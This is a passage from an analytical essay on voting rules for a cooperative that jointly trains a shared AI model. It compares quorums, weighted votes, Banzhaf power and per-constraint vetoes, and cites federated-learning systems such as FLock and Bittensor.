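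PoCQ also shows its system failing when half the participants are malicious. With eight of 20 participants sending reversed updates, the shared model was 77.6% accurate. With ten, accuracy fell to 13.2%, and the system excluded 96% of honest updates because the attackers now determined what looked normal. Larger committees did not help, since they drew on the same participants.

### Error rates under a quorum

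All of these systems ask every validator the same factual question, whether someone has poisoned an update. A quorum is at its strongest there. As before, let each of $n$ validators independently pass a harmful update with probability $a$ and reject a harmless one with probability $b$. If an update needs $k$ passes, then

$$P(\text{false admission}) = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j} a^j (1-a)^{n-j}$$

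$$P(\text{wrongful refusal}) = \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \binom{n}{j} (1-b)^j\, b^{\,n-j}$$

Each term is the probability of exactly $j$ passes, and $\binom{n}{j}$ counts the ways of choosing which validators give them. Suppose the rule requires two passes from three validators, with $a = 0.10$ and $b = 0.05$. A harmful update gets in if exactly two validators miss it, with probability $3 \times 0.10^2 \times 0.90 = 0.027$, or if all three do, with probability 0.001, for a total of 2.8%. The rule refuses a harmless update if at least two validators reject it, with probability $3 \times 0.05^2 \times 0.95 + 0.05^3 \approx 0.7\%$.

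| Passes needed | Harmful update admitted | Harmless update refused |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 27.1% | 0.01% |
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.1% | 14.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 2.3% |

Requiring approval from two of three validators admits fewer harmful updates and refuses fewer harmless ones than relying on a single validator. Compared with unanimity, it admits more harmful updates but refuses fewer harmless ones. In 1,000 updates of which 20 are harmful, the majority rule admits 0.56 harmful updates on average and refuses 7 harmless ones, while unanimity admits 0.02 and refuses about 140. At these rates, unanimity is worthwhile only if a false admission does more than about 246 times the damage of a wrongful refusal. Adding validators can avoid this trade-off, since requiring approval from four of five makes fewer errors of both kinds than requiring it from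 three of three.

The gap between the rules widens when one of the three validators is hostile.

| Third validator | Unanimity: harmful admitted | Unanimity: harmless refused | Majority: harmful admitted | Majority: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.1% | 14.3% | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| Always rejects | 0% | 100% | 1% | 9.8% |
| Always passes | 1% | 9.8% | 19% | 0.3% |

A majority rule can still admit updates when one validator always rejects, but a validator that always passes raises false admissions from 2.8% to 19%. Under unanimity, a validator that always rejects blocks every update, while one that always passes adds fewer false admissions than it would under a majority. A cooperative therefore has a reason to prefer the majority if it mainly fears obstruction, and unanimity if it mainly fears infiltration.

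None of this applies when members check different constraints. Passes from the military and fairness validators are enough for a majority, so at the same error rates a majority rule admits 91% of updates that break only the insurance limit, while unanimity admits 9%. *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* includes a comparison in which a majority admitted a harmful edit.

A cooperative can still use majorities to make each check more reliable. Suppose it runs three validators for each of its three constraints, takes a majority vote within each group, and admits an update only if all three groups pass it. It would admit 2.8% of updates that break one constraint and refuse 2.2% of harmless ones. With one validator per constraint and a unanimous vote required, it would admit 9% of the updates that break one constraint and refuse 14.3% of the harmless ones. The improvement requires nine validators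 instead of three, and their errors have to be independent.

### Majority as a fair procedure

Majority rule also has a defence that doesn't depend on error rates. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that it is the only rule for choosing between two options that meets four conditions. As Hansen (2009) sets out in slides with the same title, each voter prefers the first option (+1), prefers the second (−1) or is indifferent (0), and the group's decision takes one of the same three values. The conditions are:

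- Decisiveness: the rule gives exactly one result for every pattern of votes.
- Anonymity: only the number of votes on each side matters, so two voters can swap votes without changing the result.
- Neutrality: the rule treats both options alike, so if every voter switches sides, the result switches too.
- Positive responsiveness: if the vote is tied or favours an option, and one voter moves towards that option, the option wins.

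The proof starts from anonymity, which makes the result depend only on the number of votes on each side. If the counts are equal, switching every vote leaves them unchanged, so by neutrality the result must be a tie. By positive responsiveness, an extra vote for either side then breaks the tie in that side's favor.

Unanimity fails neutrality, because two passes and one rejection keep the current model, and so do one pass and two rejections. A defender of majority rule can say that this arbitrarily favours members who prefer the current model. A defender of unanimity can reply that an update and the current model are different kinds of option, because the members already have experience with the current model. Anonymity is also debatable in a cooperative where the insurance member is the only one that measures insurance scoring.

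Validators don't quite fit May's framework. A vote in his theorem compares two options, while a validator with a fixed limit only checks the updated model against that limit. With a limit of 5 points, the fairness validator rejects an update that narrows the gap from 7 to 6, even though its owner would prefer the new model. The majority verdict can therefore differ from what most owners would prefer.

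Rae (1969), in *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*, gave another argument for majority rule. He imagined a committee member who has to choose a quorum before knowing what proposals will come. The committee may then refuse a proposal that the member supports, or adopt one that the member opposes. Rae assumed that each member is equally likely to support or oppose a proposal, that members decide independently, that all issues matter equally, and that the two bad outcomes are equally bad. Under these assumptions, a majority minimizes how often either one happens. Taylor (1969), in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*, proved that simple majority is the only rule that does this.

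With three members, majority rule goes against a member only when both of the others disagree with it, which happens 25% of the time. Under unanimity, a member never gets a change it opposes, but 37.5% of the time it favours a change that at least one of the others blocks.

Rae's result depends on his last assumption, which, like May's neutrality, treats change and no change alike. Rae noted that a conservative might give more weight to unwanted change. With three members, majority rule and unanimity differ only when exactly one member objects. A typical member is the objector in a third of those cases and a supporter in the rest, so it should prefer unanimity if it considers an unwanted change more than twice as bad as an unwanted refusal. A member that is the objector in half of those cases, as the military member might be, should prefer unanimity if it considers an unwanted change even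 slightly worse. In a cooperative of ten, a typical member would need to consider an unwanted change more than nine times as bad to prefer unanimity to nine of ten.

The assumption of independence matters for similar reasons. *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule* (Schmitz and Tröger, 2010) found that majority rule gives everyone the best expected result in many situations, but that other rules can be better for every member when preferences are correlated.

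### Majorities that run in a circle

May's theorem covers a choice between two options, but a cooperative that keeps training its model faces a long series of options, and majority decisions across that series can contradict each other. Suppose each validator scores models, with lower scores being better, and passes an update only if it scores lower than the current model.

| Model | Military score | Insurance score | Fairness gap |
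|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 1 |

If A is the current model, the insurance and fairness validators pass an update to C. From C, the military and insurance validators pass an update to B. From B, the military and fairness validators pass an update to A. After three approved updates, the cooperative is back where it started. This cycle arises even though each member's preferences are consistent, because a different pair forms the majority each time. The model the cooperative has when training ends therefore depends on the order of proposals.

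A series of majority decisions can also leave everyone worse off. Suppose lower scores are better, all three scores start at 2, and each update lowers two of them by 0.1 and raises the third by 1. Two validators pass every update, but after three updates, with each member losing once, all three scores are 2.8. Fixed limits stop this from continuing indefinitely, because any model that two of three validators pass breaks at most one limit. But a proposer can still choose which limit to break, and choose a different one with the next update.

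A higher quorum makes circles harder to form. Greenberg (1979), in *Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives*, worked out how high it has to be. Call an outcome stable if no alternative has enough supporters to replace it. If the options vary along $m$ independent dimensions, a stable outcome is certain to exist, whatever the $n$ members' preferences, exactly when the quorum $k$ satisfies

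$$k > \frac{m}{m+1}\, n$$

Each independently adjustable behaviour that members disagree about counts as one dimension. The table gives the smallest quorum that meets the condition.

| Contested behaviours | Quorum must exceed | 3 members | 10 members | 100 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 6 | 51 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 3 | 7 | 67 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 3 | 8 | 76 |
| 9 | 9/10 | 3 | 10 | 91 |
| 20 | 20/21 | 3 | 10 | 96 |

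With one contested behaviour, a simple majority is enough to guarantee a stable model. A federation whose clients all care only about keeping out poisoned updates is roughly in this position. The required quorum rises with the number of contested behaviours and reaches unanimity at $n - 1$. A cooperative in which every member brings its own constraint has at least $n$, so it needs unanimity to guarantee a stable model. Even Wicksell's seven-eighths quorum guarantees stability for at most six contested behaviours, and the owners of a shared language model could easily disagree about more.

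Greenberg's condition covers the worst case. If members' preferences align, a much smaller quorum may never produce a circle. The theorem also assumes that members' preferences are convex, which roughly means a compromise between two acceptable models is acceptable too. It further assumes that every such compromise is available, but trainers can't always produce a network with exactly the mixture of behaviours they want. Greenberg's version for a finite list of $T$ options needs neither assumption, and requires a quorum above $(T-1)/T$ of the members. For the three models in the circle above, that again means all three members.

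A majority would be enough if members voted on one behaviour at a time, because each decision would then have a single dimension. But members have to accept or refuse each update whole, with all the behaviours it changes. *Complexities of Majority Voting* points out that even if each issue has its own majority, there is quite likely no majority that agrees across several issues.

Other voting rules can also produce circles, so the objection isn't specific to majority rule. *On the Robustness of Majority Rule* proves that for any other voting rule there is some range of preferences over which majority rule ranks the options consistently and the other rule does not.

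A veto is another way to secure stability. *On the Existence of the Core of a Characteristic Function Game* (Ishikawa and Nakamura, 1979) restates and proves an earlier theorem of Nakamura's. When the number of options is finite, a rule guarantees a stable outcome if and only if some member belongs to every group large enough to win, and so has a veto, or the number of options is below a limit that depends on the rule. That limit, now called the Nakamura number, is the smallest number of winning groups that have no member in common. If two of three members must approve, any two winning pairs share a member but all three pairs together do not, so the number is three and the rule guarantees stability with at most two options. If four of five must approve, each winning group can leave out only one member, so it takes five groups to leave out everybody, and the rule guarantees stability with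 at most four options.

A member that belongs to every winning group has a veto. Updates could go in a circle only if that member preferred each model to the one before it, all the way back to the first, which is impossible if its preferences are consistent. One veto holder is enough to rule out circles, however many behaviours the members disagree about. If the cooperative above required the military member's pass plus one other, then wherever training began, it would end at model A, which the military member likes best and the insurance member likes least.

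## The case for weighted votes

A majority rule gives every validator one vote, even if one validator is far more accurate than the rest, its owner supplied most of the computing power, or its constraint protects many more people. Weighted voting can account for reliability, stake or the population affected, but these criteria often call for different weights. For example, the most accurate validator may belong to the smallest contributor, and the member that represents the most people may have contributed almost nothing.

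### Reliability

Suppose first that all the validators test for the same harm. Validator $i$ gives the right verdict with probability $p_i$, whether the update is harmful or harmless, and the validators' errors are independent. Harmful and harmless updates are equally common, and both kinds of error cost the same. A harmless update gets a pass from validator $i$ with probability $p_i$, and a harmful one with probability $1-p_i$, so a pass multiplies the odds that the update is harmless by $p_i/(1-p_i)$. A rejection divides the odds by the same amount. Together the verdicts give

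$$\frac{P(\text{harmless})}{P(\text{harmful})} = \prod_{i \text{ passes}} \frac{p_i}{1-p_i} \; \prod_{i \text{ rejects}} \frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

The cooperative should admit the update when these odds exceed 1. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, and the condition becomes a weighted vote:

$$\sum_{i \text{ passes}} w_i > \sum_{i \text{ rejects}} w_i, \qquad w_i = \ln \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

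The economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush showed in 1982 that no other rule makes fewer errors under these assumptions. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) gives a short proof. Any pattern of verdicts could come from a harmless update or a harmful one. No rule can be right in both cases, so the best a rule can do is pick the more probable one, which the log-odds rule always does.

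| Accuracy | Weight |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 70% | 0.85 |
| 80% | 1.39 |
| 90% | 2.20 |
| 95% | 2.94 |
| 99% | 4.60 |

If three validators have accuracies of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7, the best one has a weight of 2.20 and the other two have a combined weight of 1.69. The best validator therefore decides every time, and the weighted vote is right 90% of the time. A simple majority is right when all three validators are right ($0.9 \times 0.7^2 = 0.441$), when the best and one other are ($0.9 \times 2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.378$), or when only the two weaker ones are ($0.1 \times 0.7^2 = 0.049$). That adds up to 86.8%, so giving the two weaker validators equal votes makes the decision less accurate.

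The two weaker validators would be useful if the best one were a little less accurate. At 80% accuracy, its weight would be only 1.39, so the other two could outvote it, and the majority would be right 82.6% of the time. A third weaker validator, also 70% accurate, would help even if the best one stayed at 90%. The three could then overrule the best one when they all disagreed with it, which would raise accuracy to 91%.

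With only two validators, the rule follows the more accurate one, as *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) points out. A validator that is right half the time has a weight of zero, a case that *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) also notes. One that is right only 10% of the time has a weight of −2.20, so the rule counts its rejections as passes and gives them as much weight as the votes of a validator that is right 90% of the time.

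The same method can set the quorum. The validators in the earlier examples miss 10% of harmful updates and reject 5% of harmless ones. A pass therefore multiplies the odds that an update is harmless by $0.95/0.10 = 9.5$, and a rejection divides them by $0.90/0.05 = 18$, so a rejection is stronger evidence than a pass. Two passes and one rejection multiply the odds by $9.5^2/18 \approx 5$. If 20 updates in 1,000 are harmful, the odds rise from 49 to 1 to about 246 to 1. This is why unanimity became better than a majority at a damage ratio of about 246.

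### Estimating accuracy

Tests on known updates give a cooperative only an estimate of each validator's accuracy. Berend and Kontorovich show that no rule based on such test results is best for every possible set of true accuracies. The obvious method, putting each validator's test score into the log-odds formula, fails when a validator gets every test right. Its estimated accuracy is then 100% and its weight is infinite, so it outvotes all the others combined. A validator whose true accuracy is 70% has a 2.8% chance of getting ten out of ten.

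For small samples, Berend and Kontorovich also analyse a more cautious weight, the estimated accuracy minus one half. With accurate estimates, the three validators above would get 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2. The best validator would only tie with the other two combined, so the rule would lose most of the advantage of having one excellent validator.

*Towards Group Learning* (2022) considers judges who estimate the experts' accuracy and make mistakes themselves. A judge who is right with probability $p_j$ perceives an expert of accuracy $p_e$ as having accuracy

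$$p_j p_e + (1-p_j)(1-p_e)$$

When an imperfect judge scores the validators, every estimate of their accuracy is pulled towards 50%. Suppose three validators are right 85%, 70% and 70% of the time. With correct weights, the best one would always decide the outcome. A judge who is right 80% of the time would estimate their accuracy at 71%, 62% and 62%, and the resulting weights would let the two weaker validators outvote the best one. This lowers the rule's accuracy only slightly, from 85% to 84.7%.

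Dependence between validators can do much more damage. Suppose one validator is right 90% of the time, and two others, each right 80% of the time, run the same software and always agree. The formula gives the pair a combined weight of 2.77, against 2.20 for the more accurate validator, so the pair always wins and accuracy falls from 90% to 80%. A second copy of a validator doubles its influence without adding any information.

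### Accuracy at different tasks

Log-odds weights only make sense if every validator tests for the same fact. In the cooperative with three constraints, suppose the military validator is right 99% of the time about military use, the insurance validator 95% of the time about insurance scoring, and the fairness validator 80% of the time about fairness. Their weights are 4.60, 2.94 and 1.39. Now suppose an update breaks only the insurance limit, so the insurance validator rejects it and the other two pass it. All three verdicts are correct, but the rule admits the update by 5.99 to 2.94.

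The military validator also outweighs the other two combined, so its pass alone would admit an update that broke both the insurance and fairness limits. Because the validator is accurate at spotting targeting ability, its owner would also control questions it never tests.

If members disagree about what counts as harm, they can't agree on which validators are accurate, and whoever labels the test updates decides the matter. If the labels come from members that see nothing wrong with insurance scoring, the insurance validator's correct rejections count as errors and its weight falls. Reliability weights are therefore best for a panel of validators that all check the same constraint, where they can replace a simple majority vote. They can't determine how much one constraint should count against another.

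### Stake

Stake can mean what a member has contributed, such as data or computing power, or what it stands to lose. One argument for weighting by stake is that a member with more to lose has more reason to check updates carefully. Another is that large contributors may refuse to join if small ones can outvote them. A third, practical argument applies to open networks, where anyone can register a thousand accounts. One vote per account gives control to whoever registers the most, and requiring a deposit for votes makes those extra votes cost money.

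*Defending Against Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning with Blockchain* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes FLock, a federated learning system that requires deposits from voters but does not weight votes by them. In each round, the system randomly chooses some clients to propose updates and others to vote. Every voter deposits the same number of tokens and has one vote. Each voter tests the combined update on its private data and votes to pass it if the score is at least 95% of the previous round's. The system accepts the update if more voters pass it than reject it. It then divides the losing voters' deposits among the winning voters and permanently removes any client that can no longer pay.

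The main experiment had 50 clients with 64 tokens each and predicted whether borrowers would default on loans. With 40% of clients malicious, the model was 95.5% accurate under FLock's rule and 70.9% without it. With no malicious clients, ordinary federated learning reached 97.5%. In a separate test with only honest proposers, voters that always voted dishonestly ran out of tokens within about 40 rounds. From then on, Dong and colleagues assumed that malicious clients would propose bad updates but vote honestly, so the accuracy figures do not cover attacks that combine bad updates with dishonest votes.

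That assumption rests on a proof that dishonest voting loses money. The proof treats every possible share of malicious voters, from none to all, as equally likely, and gives an average loss of about 31% of the deposit per vote. It also assumes that all honest voters agree, but an honest voter that disagrees with the majority pays the same penalty as a malicious one.

*Cortex-FL* builds on FLock's deposits and penalties. In each round, voters download the proposed updates, check that the numbers in them are well formed, and combine them before voting. In the demonstration on four computers, a voter passed the new model only if its error on the voter's own data was lower than the previous model's. The organiser's training data contained only pictures of cats and dogs, while the other participants had birds, ships and trucks. The organiser could therefore honestly reject an update that made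 the model much better at recognising ships but slightly worse at recognising cats, while everyone else passed it. If *Cortex-FL* penalises losing voters as FLock does, it would penalise the organiser for reporting its result correctly.

### What penalties do to honest dissent

Suppose the three cooperative members vote by majority under FLock's penalties, and the insurance validator warns of harm. Let $u$ be the chance that both other members pass the update, $r$ the chance that both reject it, and $s$ the chance that they split. If the insurance member rejects, it loses its deposit $\gamma$ when both others pass. If it passes, it loses its deposit when both others reject. When they split, it wins either way and collects half of the loser's deposit, but its vote decides whether the update goes in. Let $H$ be the value that it places on keeping the update out. It does better to reject only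 if

$$sH > (u - r)\gamma$$

If each of the other validators independently passes the update with probability 0.9, then $u = 0.81$, $r = 0.01$ and $s = 0.18$. The insurance member should reject only if blocking the update is worth more to it than about 4.4 deposits. If it cares only about the deposits, it should vote with the expected majority regardless of what its own validator finds.

A member that keeps dissenting also loses its vote. With 64 tokens and a deposit of 8, it can cast eight lone rejections, and FLock would remove it at the ninth. The penalty is hardest on members who can see something in their data that the others cannot. If more than half of FLock's voters missed an attack, as nearly happened in Andreina and colleagues' experiments, the voters that caught it would lose tokens to the majority.

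FLock's documentation, *Voting Process*, describes a penalty that depends on whether the voter was on the losing side and how far its score was from the final combined score. If the penalty grows with that distance, an honest voter has a reason to understate a serious problem.

Proposers face a similar risk. When the voters reject a combined update, every client that contributed to it loses its deposit, including the honest ones. Dong and colleagues found that when many clients were malicious, larger deposits could also drive honest proposers out sooner.

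### Stake as voting weight

Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants for AI work, weights validators by stake. Its validators score contributors, and the scores determine how much each contributor earns. Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* defines a ceiling for each contributor as the highest score supported by validators who together hold at least half of the stake. The system lowers any higher score to that ceiling, and the validator that gave the score can lose part of its reward.

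Suppose three validators hold 60%, 30% and 10% of the stake. The largest gives a contributor a score of 0.1 and the other two give 0.4. Only 40% of the stake supports 0.4, so the ceiling is 0.1, and the two validators that agreed with each other risk a penalty. A validator with more than half of the stake always sets the ceiling. Validators with more stake also tend to earn more rewards, which can give them more votes.

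Bittensor's analysis uses "majority" and "honest" interchangeably, and calls the minority a "cabal". Its simulations suggest that the protection weakens as validators' opinions diverge. Honest participants had to supply 60% of the network's value to keep 60% of the stake when scores on each side were uniform, and 73% when the scores varied widely.

This network produced a large language model, Covenant-72B, in 2026. The model has 72 billion weights and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. Anyone with suitable hardware could contribute. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, report that an average of 24.4 participants submitted updates per round and that the system admitted an average of 16.9 of them, with a limit of 20.

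In the scoring system, called Gauntlet, a validator measures the model's error on a sample of text before and after applying a small step of a contributor's update. The score is the reduction in error. The validator also compares the improvement on text assigned to that contributor with the improvement on random text, which helps detect participants that copy another's update. It ranks contributors over many rounds because individual scores are noisy.

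*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier Gauntlet run that trained a model with 1.2 billion weights. Several validators could combine their scores through Yuma Consensus, weighted by stake, to set payments. But for simplicity, the validator with the most stake alone chose the contributors whose updates went into the model.

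Gauntlet's scores measure training error, so they cannot reflect an objection to insurance scoring or military use. An update that made the model much better at pricing insurance risk would score well if it also predicted text better.

Formal weights can also be misleading about who is in control. In April 2026, Covenant AI, the company behind the model, left Bittensor. According to BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor*, Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, alleged that Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves had far more control than the network's public image suggested, and that the network had suspended payments to Covenant's projects. BTC-ECHO noted that nobody had independently confirmed the allegations.

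### Several kinds of stakeholder

*Trustless Federated Learning at Edge-Scale* (Onobhayedo and Oamen, 2025) proposes giving votes to four groups. It would weight contributors by reputation, people who pay for the model by how much they pay, validator operators by their deposits, and outside stakeholders by the tokens they hold. Nobody has yet built this design.

These weighted votes set policies, such as the limits for toxicity, privacy leaks and fairness, not the fate of individual updates. A new policy takes effect at least five rounds after someone proposes it, which gives contributors time to leave first. The system tests each new model against the limits in force and refuses it if it fails a single test, a rule close to unanimity.

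Onobhayedo and Oamen use quadratic scaling to keep the richest participants from dominating. In its usual form, this gives a participant votes equal to the square root of its stake, so someone with 100 times as much stake gets ten times as many votes. But a participant can gain votes by splitting its stake across accounts. With $1,000 in one account it has about 32 votes, but with $10 in each of 100 accounts it has about 316. Onobhayedo and Oamen want votes to belong to people and not to the computers they operate, but that would prevent splitting only if the system could tell when two accounts had the same owner.

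Combining the classes also requires someone to decide how much reputation equals a dollar of payments, and that choice may matter more than any individual vote.

### The population affected

A third possible basis for weights is the number of people an update affects. If one member represents 4 million people whom the model will assess for insurance and another represents 1 million who will use it for translation, equal votes give each translation user four times as much representation.

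Lionel Penrose argued in 1946 that weights in direct proportion to population give people in larger populations too much influence. Suppose each representative follows the majority vote of the people it represents, who vote independently and are equally likely to vote either way. One person's chance of deciding the vote in a population of $N$ is then about $\sqrt{2/(\pi N)}$, which is 1 in 1,250 for a million people and 1 in 2,500 for four million. To give everyone equal influence, the representative of the larger population therefore needs twice as much power, not four times as much.

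Penrose's calculation doesn't directly apply to a validator whose owner sets its limit without asking anyone. Weighting by population also protects minorities poorly. If the fairness constraint exists to protect a group that makes up 2% of the model's users, their representative gets 2% of the votes, and the majority that the constraint is meant to restrain gets the other 98%.

### Why weight is not power

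Whatever the weights are based on, a member's share of the votes can differ greatly from its influence over decisions. The American lawyer John Banzhaf proposed a measure of that influence in his 1965 article *Weighted Voting Doesn't Work*. A member is critical to a combination of members if their passes would admit an update, but the update would fail without that member's pass. A member's Banzhaf power is the number of combinations to which it is critical, divided by the sum of these numbers for all members.

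Suppose three parties have weights of 50, 49 and 1, and an update needs 51.

| Parties that pass | Weight | Parties whose withdrawal would defeat the update |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 99 | First, second |
| First and third | 51 | First, third |
| All three | 100 | First |

The second and third parties have a combined weight of 50, which is too little to admit an update without the first, so the first party has a veto. The first party has three of the five marks and the others have one each, which gives powers of 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. The second party therefore has the same power as the third, despite having 49 times its weight.

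Banzhaf's measure treats all combinations of votes as equally likely, which can understate the value of a veto. If every validator passes 95% of updates, the first party's vote is decisive unless both others reject, so it is decisive 99.75% of the time. The second party's vote is decisive only when the first passes and the third rejects, which happens 4.75% of the time.

The same weights can also produce very different rules. The earlier example gave the military member a weight of 0.5, the insurance member 0.3 and the fairness member 0.2.

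| Quorum | Passes needed | Military power | Insurance power | Fairness power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | Military and at least one other | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| 0.75 | Military and insurance | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0.85 | All three | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

At a quorum of 0.75, the fairness validator's verdict never changes the result, even though it has a fifth of the votes. With three members and a quorum above half, weighted voting can produce only five kinds of rule: one member decides alone, two particular members must both agree, one member has a veto but needs support from either of the others, any two members are enough, or all three must agree. There is no point in arguing over whether a member should have 49% or 45% of the votes if both produce the same rule.

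Quadratic scaling can therefore remove a large member's veto as well as reduce its influence. The square roots of 50, 49 and 1 are about 7.07, 7 and 1. If an update needs more than half of the total, any two parties can now admit it. The first party loses its veto, and all three have equal power.

From 1958 to 1972, Luxembourg had a vote in the Council of the European Economic Community, where national ministers voted on laws, but it had no power over qualified-majority decisions on proposals from the Commission, the Community's executive. France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes to pass. Luxembourg could change the result only if the other members cast exactly 11 votes in favour, which was impossible because each of them had an even number of votes. Its Banzhaf power in these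 decisions was therefore zero. A smaller class of decisions also required the 12 votes to come from at least four countries, so Luxembourg could affect the result there.

When Britain, Denmark and Ireland joined in 1973, the Community adopted new weights. Luxembourg's share of the votes fell from 5.9% to 3.4% (2 of 58), but its power grew. A proposal now needed 41 votes, and the four largest countries had 40 between them, so Luxembourg could supply the missing vote. A cooperative should therefore recalculate each member's power whenever a member joins or leaves or the quorum changes.

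### A veto in proportion to weight

Power can follow weight much more closely if members choose from a list of models instead of voting on one update at a time. In *The Proportional Veto Principle*, published in 1981, the French economist Hervé Moulin proposed that each group should be able to strike out a share of the options in proportion to its size. With $m$ options, a group $S$ with a share $w(S)$ of the votes can strike out

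$$v(S) = \lceil m \, w(S) \rceil - 1$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. For 101 candidate models and weights of 50, 49 and 1, the three parties can strike out 50, 49 and 1 models. That leaves exactly one. The second party now has 49 times as many strikes as the third, although the two had equal power in the vote with a quorum of 51.

With ten candidates and three equal members, each member can strike out three models. They can take turns, each removing the models it likes least from those still on the list. The survivor can't be among any member's three worst options. A group acting together also can't force a result that all its members prefer to the survivor, because it doesn't have enough strikes to remove all the models that don't meet that condition. The current model can be one of the ten, and members can strike it out like any other.

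The method requires members to rank models, not just pass or reject them. It also needs a reasonably long list of models. With only two options, an update and the current model, one member out of three has no strikes and two members together have one, so the method becomes majority rule. A limited number of strikes also can't guarantee that the chosen model stays within a fixed limit. If five of the ten models break the insurance constraint, the insurance member can remove only three of them.

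Whoever draws up the list can exploit this by adding near-copies of a model that one member opposes, so that the member runs out of strikes. *Policy Aggregation*, a 2024 paper by Parand Alamdari, Soroush Ebadian and Ariel Procaccia, avoids the problem by considering every possible policy. A policy is a rule by which an AI system chooses its actions, and people rank policies by how well each serves their goals. The paper represents each policy as a point in a geometric space, based on how often it would take each action in each situation. A group with a third of the people can then veto roughly a third of the space by volume, and near-copies take up almost no extra volume. The paper gives a way to find a policy that survives these vetoes, to within a small tolerance. The space of a language model's possible behaviours is far too large to map this way, so a cooperative would have to work from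 a list and agree on who may add to it.

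## The case for vetoes limited to each party's own constraint

A per-constraint veto gives each member full control over one subject and none over the rest, whereas weighted votes give each member some influence over every update. Before training, the members agree on a list of constraints and name an owner for each. When a proposer submits an update, a matching test marks the constraints the update affects, and only the owners of those constraints can refuse it.

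In the three-member cooperative, an update trained on satellite photographs might affect only military use, so only the military member could refuse it. An update trained on medical claims might affect both insurance scoring and fairness, so the member responsible for either one could refuse it.

The rule suits members who care a great deal about one thing and much less about the rest. Under a majority rule, the other two members can outvote the insurance member on the one question that might have kept it from joining. Unanimity prevents this, but also gives the insurance member a veto over translation, which it could use to demand a larger share of the revenue. A per-constraint veto keeps the protection without that bargaining power, though an owner can still bargain over updates that affect its own subject.

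The per-constraint veto also scales better as members join. Suppose a cooperative has 20 members, and each validator independently rejects 5% of harmless updates by mistake. Unanimity would block 64% of harmless updates. The per-constraint veto would block a harmless update that affects only two constraints 9.8% of the time, however many other members there are.

Software projects have long used a similar rule. On GitHub, a site where programmers store and review code, a project can keep a file called CODEOWNERS that lists folders and the people responsible for each. With the right setting, nobody can merge a change to the payments folder until one of its owners approves, but a change to the search folder doesn't need their approval.

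Matching by folder can miss indirect effects. If the payments code uses a date function from another folder, a change to that function may break payments, but the payments owners would have no say in it. The list of owners also needs protection because anyone who can edit it can remove an owner, so GitHub advises projects to name an owner for the CODEOWNERS file itself.

### Semantic Fusion

Zaichyk (2026), in *Semantic Fusion*, applies scope matching to software agents that share a memory. The memory holds statements, such as a report that there is a survivor in a certain zone. An ontology defines what the statements can be about and which rules they must follow, and each agent has a slice of it that limits what the agent can read or write. Every update identifies the set of entities it changes, $\mathcal{E}$. An agent with slice $O_b$ checks the update only if the two overlap:

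$$O_b \cap \mathcal{E} \neq \emptyset$$

Suppose an update is admitted only if $r$ validators, including the proposer's, all accept it, and each validator accepts an invalid update with probability at most $\varepsilon$. If their errors are independent, an invalid update gets through with probability at most $\varepsilon^r$. In Zaichyk's example, three validators each miss 2% of invalid updates, so the probability is $0.02^3$, or 8 in a million.

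This is the same multiplication as under unanimity, applied only to validators whose areas overlap the change, and it depends just as heavily on their misses being independent. In the basic version of the framework, all agents apply the same validation rule to their own slices, so they would share any flaw in that rule. If a shared flaw caused half of each validator's misses, about 1% of invalid updates would get past all three, about 1,250 times the bound.

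The bound also assumes that an update takes effect only after every overlapping validator accepts it. In Zaichyk's simulation, an update entered the global record once it passed the proposer's own check, and other agents rechecked it afterwards. The simulation had 250 agents on a search-and-rescue mission and processed 11,325 updates without accepting an invalid one. But the agents' scripts produced no invalid updates, and the three that Zaichyk inserted deliberately were far too few to test a bound of 8 in a million.

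A wrongful rejection does less damage in this system than in a cooperative. An agent that wrongly rejects an update leaves its own copy of the memory unchanged but doesn't affect the others. The cooperative has only one model, so one owner's mistake keeps the update from everyone.

### Which constraints does an update affect?

Matching is easy for code and for Zaichyk's memory because each change lists the files or entities it edits. A weight update consists only of numbers, and most weights affect many behaviours. *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* avoids much of this difficulty by confining each private edit to one party's subject, but ordinary training doesn't confine updates in this way.

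A cooperative can measure the effect instead. It runs each constraint's test on the current model $\theta$ and on the updated model $\theta'$, and counts the constraint as affected if the score changes by more than a margin $\delta_i$:

$$a_i = 1 \quad \text{if} \quad |s_i(\theta') - s_i(\theta)| > \delta_i$$

The margin largely determines what kind of rule this is. Suppose a harmless translation update shifts each of 20 members' scores by a random amount, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. As before, each owner with a veto wrongly rejects 5% of harmless updates.

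| Smallest change that counts | Average number of owners with a veto | Harmless updates refused |
|---|---|---|
| Any change | 20 | 64% |
| 0.1 points | 16.8 | 58% |
| 0.5 points | 6.3 | 27% |
| 1 point | 0.9 | 4.5% |

If any change counts, every owner can veto every update, and the rule is unanimity again. Zaichyk measured a similar effect on communication among 200 agents. An update needed about 21 messages when each agent's slice covered a tenth of the subjects, but 201, the same as telling everyone, when every slice covered all of them.

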